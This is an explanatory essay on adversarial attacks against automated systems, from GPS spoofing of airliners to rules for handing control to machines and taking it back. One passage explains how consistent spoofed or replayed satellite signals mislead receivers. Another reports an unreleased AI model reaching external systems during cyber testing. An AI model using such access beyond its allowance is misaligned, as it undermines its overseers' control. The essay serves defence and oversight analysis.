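With five or more, it can check whether all the measurements fit a single position. This check can reveal a satellite that has developed a fault, but it may not reveal an attack. A spoofer who wants the receiver to report a false position x′ can time every counterfeit signal so that

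ρᵢ = |x′ − sᵢ| + c·b

An attacker can transmit false satellite navigation signals that are consistent with one another, so the receiver's measurements agree on the wrong position. The attacker has to change each signal's timing by at most 3.3 millionths of a second to move the apparent position by one kilometre. The real signals are faint after travelling some 20,000 kilometres, so a low-power transmitter can overpower them.

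Pilots usually notice jamming at once, because the satellite navigation receiver stops working. Spoofing can put a false position on their displays without warning, according to IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026). IATA, the airlines' trade association, also lists false "pull up" alerts from the terrain warning system, and missing warnings when the danger is real. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), asks airlines to report false alerts that led to a steep climb air traffic control had not expected.

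### How common is interference with aircraft?

Aircraft lost GPS signal 28.1 times per 1,000 flights in 2021, 56.1 times in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 times in 2025, according to IATA. Growth appears to have slowed, but the figures count lost signals, so they may miss cases where a receiver kept working on counterfeit ones. IATA (2026) says reported spoofing rose 193% between 2023 and 2025, compared with 67% for jamming. Better reporting could explain some of that rise. Even so, RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026) cites a belief that spoofing is 50 times as common as the roughly 6,000 incidents EASA counted for 2025. A quarter of those incidents happened during approach, when an aircraft has the least room for error.

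Interference with satellite navigation is worst near wars. GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* reports a complaint by Sweden and five neighbouring countries about Russian interference in the first four months of 2025. In April it affected more than 27% of flights in the region. RTÉ reported suspected spoofing of more than 700 flights in Gulf air corridors by March 2026. EASA's list for 25 November 2026 names 43 air traffic regions affected in the previous week, from Warsaw to Bangkok. Interference can also happen elsewhere. On 9 November, a suspected jammer affected dozens of aircraft over and around the Netherlands (Noëth, 2026, *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands*).

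Airlines had only one accident per 759,646 flights in 2025, so crews and backup systems evidently cope with most interference. But armed forces are the main source of deliberate interference, by IATA's account, and many of them are trying to stop drones and missiles. Aviation Week's *Spoofing* reports a warning that spoofing may come to affect more than the aircraft caught up in attacks on military targets. The airlines' record is good evidence that they can cope with accidental exposure to spoofing, but much weaker evidence that they could cope with an opponent trying to mislead a particular airliner.

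An air ambulance lost GPS before dawn on 14 May 2026 because the US military was jamming the signal, and it later hit a mountainside in New Mexico, killing four people. According to Funk (2026), in *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed*, the military had switched off its jammers at a controller's request, then resumed jamming after the pilots reported seeing the airport. A warning had gone out beforehand, and experts said that ground beacons or a visual approach should have been enough to land safely. Investigators have not yet determined the cause of the crash.

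The GPS jamming investigated after an air ambulance crash in New Mexico may have been a safety measure. Todd Humphreys, who took part in the 2012 drone test, says in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026) that some tests at White Sands involve spoofing, and that the Army surrounds them with jammers to drown out the counterfeit signals before they mislead civil aircraft. He thinks the air ambulance probably met this jamming. Replacing a false position with an obvious loss of signal is sensible when every crew has a good backup and is ready to use it.

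### Signed signals and inertial backup

Europe's Galileo satellites have offered authentication to all users since 24 July 2025, according to the European Commission (2025). A satellite uses a key to compute a short code, sends the code with its navigation data and publishes the key only afterwards. The receiver stores the code, waits for the key and uses it to check the code. A forger who waits for the key is too late, and the receiver holds no secret that someone could steal.

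Authentication proves who wrote the data in a navigation signal, but a receiver calculates distance from when the signal arrives. An attacker can record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with their authentication codes still valid. If every signal arrives late by the same amount, the receiver treats the delay as a clock error and reports the position of the attacker's antenna. A receiver that checks its clock for sudden jumps may detect the attack. Combining authentication with such consistency checks makes spoofing considerably harder, according to IALA, an organisation for marine navigation aids, but does not prevent jamming.

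The European Space Agency (ESA) says many existing receivers need only new software to use the service. Aviation will take longer because standards for civil aircraft receivers are only now beginning to include it. Humphreys says slow certification leaves aircraft with receivers designed more than a decade ago.

Inertial navigation needs no outside signal, so nobody can jam or spoof it by radio. Motion sensors measure each acceleration and turn, and a computer adds these up from a known starting point to estimate position. Small errors also accumulate, so a typical airliner's system might drift by one nautical mile (1.85 kilometres) an hour. IATA found that satellite navigation receivers often take more than 30 minutes to recover after interference, by which time an inertial system could be out by almost a kilometre. That error is tolerable at cruising height, but it makes the system too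 inaccurate for finding a runway in fog.

Many aircraft use GPS to correct drift in their inertial navigation system, so an attacker who falsifies the GPS position can corrupt this backup as well. Each correction pulls the inertial position towards the false one, and EASA lists errors in positions that blend the two sources among the symptoms of spoofing. The backup is therefore most useful if the aircraft stops the corrections early, before the crew has clear evidence of an attack.

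Radio beacons on the ground provide an independent check on GPS and can guide an aircraft down to the runway. EASA asks air traffic services to keep them working. Beacons cost money every year, and GPS's good normal performance makes them seem redundant, so it is tempting to close them.

### How the three domains compare

The three fields also differ in how attacks are detected and investigated. The US Federal Aviation Administration cannot detect spoofing as it happens and investigates only after someone reports it, according to GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*. Accident investigations are more thorough, but states completed only 63% of the required reports for accidents between 2019 and 2023, according to IATA. Market regulators had a record of every order from May 2010 and still took almost five years to charge Sarao. In cyber defence, an intruder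 may delete the logs that would have shown what happened.

| | Cyber defence | Financial markets | Civil navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people reverse a mistake? | They can lift a wrong block in minutes, but cannot recover stolen secrets | Often, by cancelling trades, though some losses remain | A crew can correct a wrong course if they notice in time, but a crash is final |
| How much time is there to react? | Seconds or minutes to stop an intruder spreading, and longer to repair a flaw | Milliseconds for a trade, but exchanges can stop the clock | Minutes at cruising height and seconds near the ground, with no way to pause |
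| How often do attackers practise in public? | Constantly with common attacks, but capable attackers may save their best ones | Often, and exchanges record every order | Daily in some regions, though mostly against military targets |
| Do people learn the truth afterwards? | Sometimes, if the logs survive and somebody notices the intrusion | They can usually learn who traded, but may still dispute what caused a crash | They can often reconstruct the true path, but may not learn who sent the signal |

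## When is it reasonable to hand over control?

An owner who can cancel bad trades can reasonably trust a trading program sooner than an airline can trust an automatic landing system, whose mistakes may be irreversible. People also disagree about what to require before handing over control to any automated system. Some would hand it over once the system outperforms people, and others would wait until someone has shown that it resists attack. A third group would hand over control early but limit the harm that a successful attack could do.

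### Once the machine outperforms people

The argument for handing over control early is that delay also causes deaths. In *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (RAND, 2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves model US road deaths in 500 possible futures. In one, driverless cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and improve with use. In another, regulators hold them back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. By 2070 the early cars have saved 1.1 million lives and the late ones 580,000. Introducing the cars early saved more lives over the long term in every future the researchers examined.

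Real driverless cars have done far better than 10%. Waymo (2026) reports that across 220 million miles, its cars had 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas. The company puts the reduction at 47 crashes, which implies that its cars had about 3 and human drivers would have had about 50. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped.

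All of this is evidence of normal performance. RAND lists cybersecurity as a separate issue, so the gap of 520,000 lives between the two futures does not account for attacks. If attacks did only direct harm, they would have to kill more than half a million people to reverse the result, which favors early introduction. But Kalra warns that a backlash after a single crash could halt the industry, which might lead to more deaths than anything else, and an attacker could try to cause that crash. Kalra thinks the right time for introduction is probably somewhere between the two futures.

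Koopman and Widen treat being safer than human drivers as only one of several safety requirements for driverless cars. Another is that the cars should not shift risk onto vulnerable people.

The Pentagon, now called the US Department of War (2026), applies the argument from delay to military AI. In a January memo, it tells its leaders to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". It calls for the newest AI models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release, and lists testing among the "blockers" to eliminate. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the department measures success by the rate of adoption, not by reliability. This is slightly unfair, since the department also asks for measures of "mission impact", but the memo sets no standard for resistance to attack.

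### The break-even point

Suppose a machine errs in 1% of normal cases and 90% of attacked ones, while a person doing the same job errs in 5% and 20%. Let a be the share of cases that an opponent attacks. The overall error rates are

machine: 0.01(1 − a) + 0.90a = 0.01 + 0.89a

person: 0.05(1 − a) + 0.20a = 0.05 + 0.15a

The two error rates are equal when 0.74a = 0.04, which makes a about 5.4%. If every error does the same harm, the machine is the better choice when a is below that value, and the person is better when a is above it. When a is 1%, the machine errs in 1.9% of cases and the person in 5.2%. When a is 20%, the machine errs in 18.8% and the person in 8%.

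The opponent chooses how often to attack, so the attack rate can change after an owner hands over control. Suppose opponents have attacked 1% of cases so far, and an attack costs $100 to prepare and brings in $300 if it works. It brings in an average of $60 against the person, which is less than it costs, but $270 against the machine. Handing over control because attacks have been rare would make them profitable, so they would probably increase.

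The owner should therefore compare the person's performance at today's attack rate with the machine's at the rate expected after the handover. If the rate is 1% now, the machine does better only if the rate stays below about 4.7%. If it rises to 10%, the machine will err in 9.9% of cases, nearly twice as many as the person did.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, make a similar objection to estimating the chance of a terrorist attack in the same way as the chance of an earthquake. In one of their invented examples, 46% of type A attacks have succeeded, but only 11% of type B attacks, so the defender plans to strengthen the defences against A. But elite attackers made most of the A attacks, and ordinary attackers made nearly all of the B attacks. Elite attackers succeeded 50% of the time with A and 91% with B, while ordinary attackers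 succeeded 5% of the time with A and 10% with B. Pushing either group from A to B would therefore roughly double its success rate. An owner's attack record can mislead in the same way, because a handover may attract more skilled attackers.

In earlier work that SecurityInfoWatch quotes, Cox recommends predicting the attacker's best response to each option before choosing one. If nobody can predict that response, Brown and Cox would pick the option with the smallest worst-case expected loss. If *a* could settle anywhere between 0 and 20%, the machine's worst error rate is 18.8% and the person's is 8%, so this rule favours the person. The rule is cautious and wastes the machine's advantage if the attacks never come.

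A successful attack may also do more harm than an ordinary error. If it does ten times as much, the break-even share falls from 5.4% to about 0.6%, and if it does a hundred times as much, to about 0.06%.

Average error rates also don't show that copies of a machine fail together. Suppose an opponent attacks 100 sites at once and has a 20% chance of fooling the person or machine at each one. Either way, 20 sites fail on average. If 100 people judge independently, it is very unlikely that more than 40 sites will fail. If all the sites run the same program and the attack either works on it or doesn't, there is a 20% chance that all 100 fail. A company that could survive losing 40 sites but not 100 should prefer the people. Insurers have a similar problem, and RAND's *Hacked Autonomous Vehicles* warns that some large cyberattacks on driverless cars may not be insurable.

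### Waiting until it resists attack

People who favour restraint consider a 90% failure rate under attack reason enough not to use an automated system for the job. In a 2018 white paper, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, advised armed forces to avoid machine learning wherever an adversary can influence its input, until researchers understand the attacks better and can defend against them. It warned that an opponent who can seize one automated drone may be able to seize all of them. It added that people can generally recover from cascading failures in finance or on the internet, but perhaps not from one in weapons that select targets.

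In *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems*, published in Dakota Digital Review, Mark Hagerott, a former officer on a US Navy ship with the Aegis missile defence system, compares hacked machines with disloyal people. Afghan soldiers sometimes attacked the American troops they served with, but those attacks stayed local, whereas a cyberattack could turn a whole fleet of drones against its owner. He recommends replacing people with machines more slowly, keeping older stand-alone equipment, and training crews to navigate and communicate without computers.

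Hagerott writes that humans "remain all but impervious to cyberattack". That is true of subversion but much less true of deception, because a crew that reads a false position on a screen may steer the wrong way. Hagerott's point about scale is stronger, as long as the people don't all depend on the same data.

It is hard to say when to stop waiting. A failed attack doesn't prove that a system is secure, and seven years after EFF's advice, Nasr and colleagues broke all twelve of the language-model defences they tested. A strict rule about waiting could therefore keep machine learning out of work that involves an adversary indefinitely, however much is lost by doing without it.

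Neither EFF nor Hagerott is that strict. Hagerott accepts automation where speed is critical, and recalls that Aegis could act on its own but had a key that let an officer cut off the firing signal. EFF recommended using machine learning for defensive cybersecurity, even though intruders can influence much of what a network defender reads. This recommendation is hard to reconcile with EFF's rule about input, but it makes sense if the main concern is whether people can recover from a failure.

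### When does speed justify it?

Waiting is less attractive when the opponent is fast. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, uses cyber defence as its first example. It cites the Zero Day Clock, which tracks the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack that uses it. That time fell to a year around 2021, a month in 2025 and a day in 2026, and is projected to fall to one minute by 2028. The author argues that if a person has to approve every patch, waiting for approval may make the defender lose.

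Attackers have already automated most of the steps people used to do. The Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, describes an intrusion in which AI found and exploited weaknesses and collected passwords, with people involved at only a handful of decision points.

If the person in the break-even example is too slow to stop any attack, they err in 100% of attacked cases instead of 20%. Their overall error rate is then 0.05 + 0.95a, which is higher than the machine's 0.01 + 0.89a for every value of a, even though the machine errs in 90% of attacked cases.

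Slow human approval justifies handing over control only if the delay makes loss certain, or nearly certain. The Zero Day Clock measures the time until the first attack anywhere, and any particular company will usually have longer. If that first attack typically came after most of a day, a team that approves patches within an hour would also be fast enough. Slow approval is clearly fatal when a missile is a minute away, but for many patches it is only a disadvantage.

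A fooled machine must also do no more harm than a slow person would. Suppose it does twice as much, because it shuts down a hospital's network as well as leaving the intruder inside. The machine's expected harm is then 0.01(1 − a) + 1.8a and the person's is 0.05(1 − a) + a, so they again break even, at about 4.8%. Above that share, the fast machine is worse than a person who loses every time, because its own actions add to the damage and its speed leaves less time to stop it.

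Nuclear weapons are the clearest case for accepting a slower decision, because a machine that responded instantly to a false warning could start a nuclear war. US policy forbids agencies to use AI to remove the "human 'in the loop'" from actions critical to decisions on nuclear use (DiNapoli, 2026, *The End of the Loop*), even though an incoming missile might leave a president only minutes to decide.

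The Cipher Brief article stops short of arguing for automating everything. It concedes that the evidence needed to trust most autonomous military systems doesn't exist yet, and it distinguishes patching an isolated system from a lethal strike, which nobody can reverse. Its most persuasive argument is about human checks where the reviewer can't judge the work. Microsoft hired US-based "digital escorts" to enter code changes on government systems for engineers in China, and the escorts often did not understand what they were entering. A check like that adds delay and almost no protection. The article recommends either narrowing the system's job until a person can really review its work, or admitting that the system is deciding and designing the controls accordingly.

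### Handing over within limits

A machine can often take a fast first step that people can undo. For example, an automated network defense system can isolate a computer within a second and leave a person to decide whether to wipe it. If the machine's actions are limited enough that even a successful attack on it would cause only tolerable harm, the owner can hand over control without first proving that the machine resists attack.

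Brown and Cox support this way of thinking, though they write about terrorism, not automation. They recommend that governments spend less effort guessing which attack is most likely and more on infrastructure that keeps working, or recovers quickly, after a bad one. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, lists setting an AI agent's permissions and constraints before it starts as a necessary part of oversight. The fieldwork was about mistakes, but restricting an agent's permissions also limits what an attacker can do by misleading it.

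Suppose a payment program saves a company $50,000 a month, and the bank caps what an attacker could take through it at $20,000 a month. Handing over control saves money even if every attack succeeds, so the owner does not need to know how likely attacks are to succeed. With a cap of $200,000, it saves money only if losses to attackers average less than $50,000 a month, and the owner would need evidence that the program resists attacks to believe that. Tighter limits therefore reduce the evidence an owner needs.

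Limiting an automated system's actions doesn't suit every job. A missile defence system that may fire at only one missile in ten is of little use, and it could still fire at an airliner by mistake, which would be intolerable even once.

Owners must also choose which cases the machine handles. One common design gives each case to whichever person or program seems likely to handle it best. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) shows that small changes to inputs can send cases to the wrong decider or overload one of the deciders. In the paper's example, an attacker steers extra cases to a partner who earns a fee for each. The paper proposes a training method that protects the choice of decider against input changes up to a fixed size.

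A simpler precaution is to decide which work to hand over using something an opponent can't disguise, such as the size of a payment. This is a better criterion than the system's confidence, since the Go program KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% in games it was about to lose. The owner would also need to cap the monthly total, to limit how much someone could take by splitting a large payment into small ones.

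### Assurance cases

An assurance case sets out why an owner believes a system is fit to use. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) quotes a standard definition of it as "a reasoned and compelling argument, supported by a body of evidence" that the system will work as intended in a defined setting. The people writing the case start with one main claim and break it into smaller ones until they can attach evidence to each. The notation explained in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) also includes defeaters, which are possible facts that would undermine the evidence.

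Suppose a company wants a program to isolate office computers that seem infected. The main claim might be that, for the next 90 days, the program can safely isolate up to five computers an hour without approval. The threat model is an outsider who knows the program's design but has no administrator password. A short case could look like this:

| Branch | Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
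| Normal performance | The program wrongly isolates fewer than one healthy computer per 1,000 checks | 3,000 checks on healthy computers in ordinary use, with no errors | All the checks took place in a quiet month |
| Resistance to false alarms | An outsider cannot make the program isolate more than five computers an hour | The network equipment enforces the limit, and a fully informed red team failed to exceed it | An outsider might choose the five computers that matter most |
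| Resistance to evasion | An intruder who hides from the program is no harder to catch than before | The security team still makes its own checks | The team may check less carefully because the program rarely misses anything |
| Resistance to subversion | The running program is the one that the red team attacked | A separate computer compares hashes every hour | An intruder might control that computer too |

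The company has to answer each defeater, for example by barring the program from ever isolating the computers that run its payroll. The separate branches also make it harder to present the 3,000 clean checks as evidence of resistance to attack.

Some steps in such an argument need extra care when there is an opponent. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) discusses one of them, substitution, which replaces a claim with another that is easier to support. For example, "an outsider cannot exceed the limit" can become "our red team did not exceed the limit", which is a much weaker claim.

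*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a barrier argument, in which a second safeguard, such as human review, catches what an automatic filter misses. Human review adds little if whatever fools the filter also fools the reviewer.

A careful safety case may find that control should not be handed over. The debate sketch, which covers a method of training AI systems, concludes that its argument is "not strong with current techniques". The people who write a safety case usually want permission to go ahead, so someone else should look for defeaters, or reasons the argument might fail.

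### When to take control back

An owner should decide before handing over control what would make them take it back, because it will be harder to think clearly during an attack.

A software change is one reason to reconsider how much control a system should have, since the red team attacked the old version. The Department of War's 30-day target leaves little time to test each new model before it replaces the last one. A reasonable compromise is to run the new version under tighter limits until a red team has attacked it.

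An opponent's new countermeasure can also make the evidence out of date, even if the software stays the same. Owners could treat a new countermeasure as grounds for a new review, just as Directive 3000.09 treats some modifications to weapons. If researchers publish an attack on a similar system, owners should assume it works on theirs until a test shows otherwise.

An unexplained failure is an easy warning to dismiss. Hagerott describes how Boeing kept trusting the software on its 737 after a first crash, until a second made the evidence undeniable. Those crashes were accidents, but when a system has an opponent, a strange failure could also be the opponent testing an attack. Suppose an owner thinks there is a 1% chance that an opponent has a working attack, which would cause a certain kind of failure in half of all months. Ordinary faults would cause the same kind of failure in 2% of months.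 After one such failure, the chance of a working attack rises to about 20%.

OpenAI withdrew some trust after a failure in August 2026. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cyber testing. The company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. A company can predict what it will lose by pausing a training run, but an army that switches off its air defences is immediately exposed to attack.

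Taking control back requires people who can still do the job. The sailors on Hagerott's ship could bypass its advanced electronics with what they called a "Get-Home Box" and steer using basic electrical and mechanical signals. Without a fallback like this, an owner may have to keep using a system they no longer trust. An opponent could also cause failures to get the system switched off, so it is often better to restrict what the system can do first and switch it off only if that isn't enough.

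The owner also needs a rule for handing control back. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a simulated policy that makes a human takeover more likely after incidents and a return to AI control more likely as time passes without one. The policy did better than leaving either the AI or the person in charge throughout. It seems right for accidents that come in clusters, because a quiet period suggests the cluster is over. But an opponent can create a quiet period by waiting, so after a suspected attack the owner should find the cause, fix it and repeat the resistance tests before handing control back.
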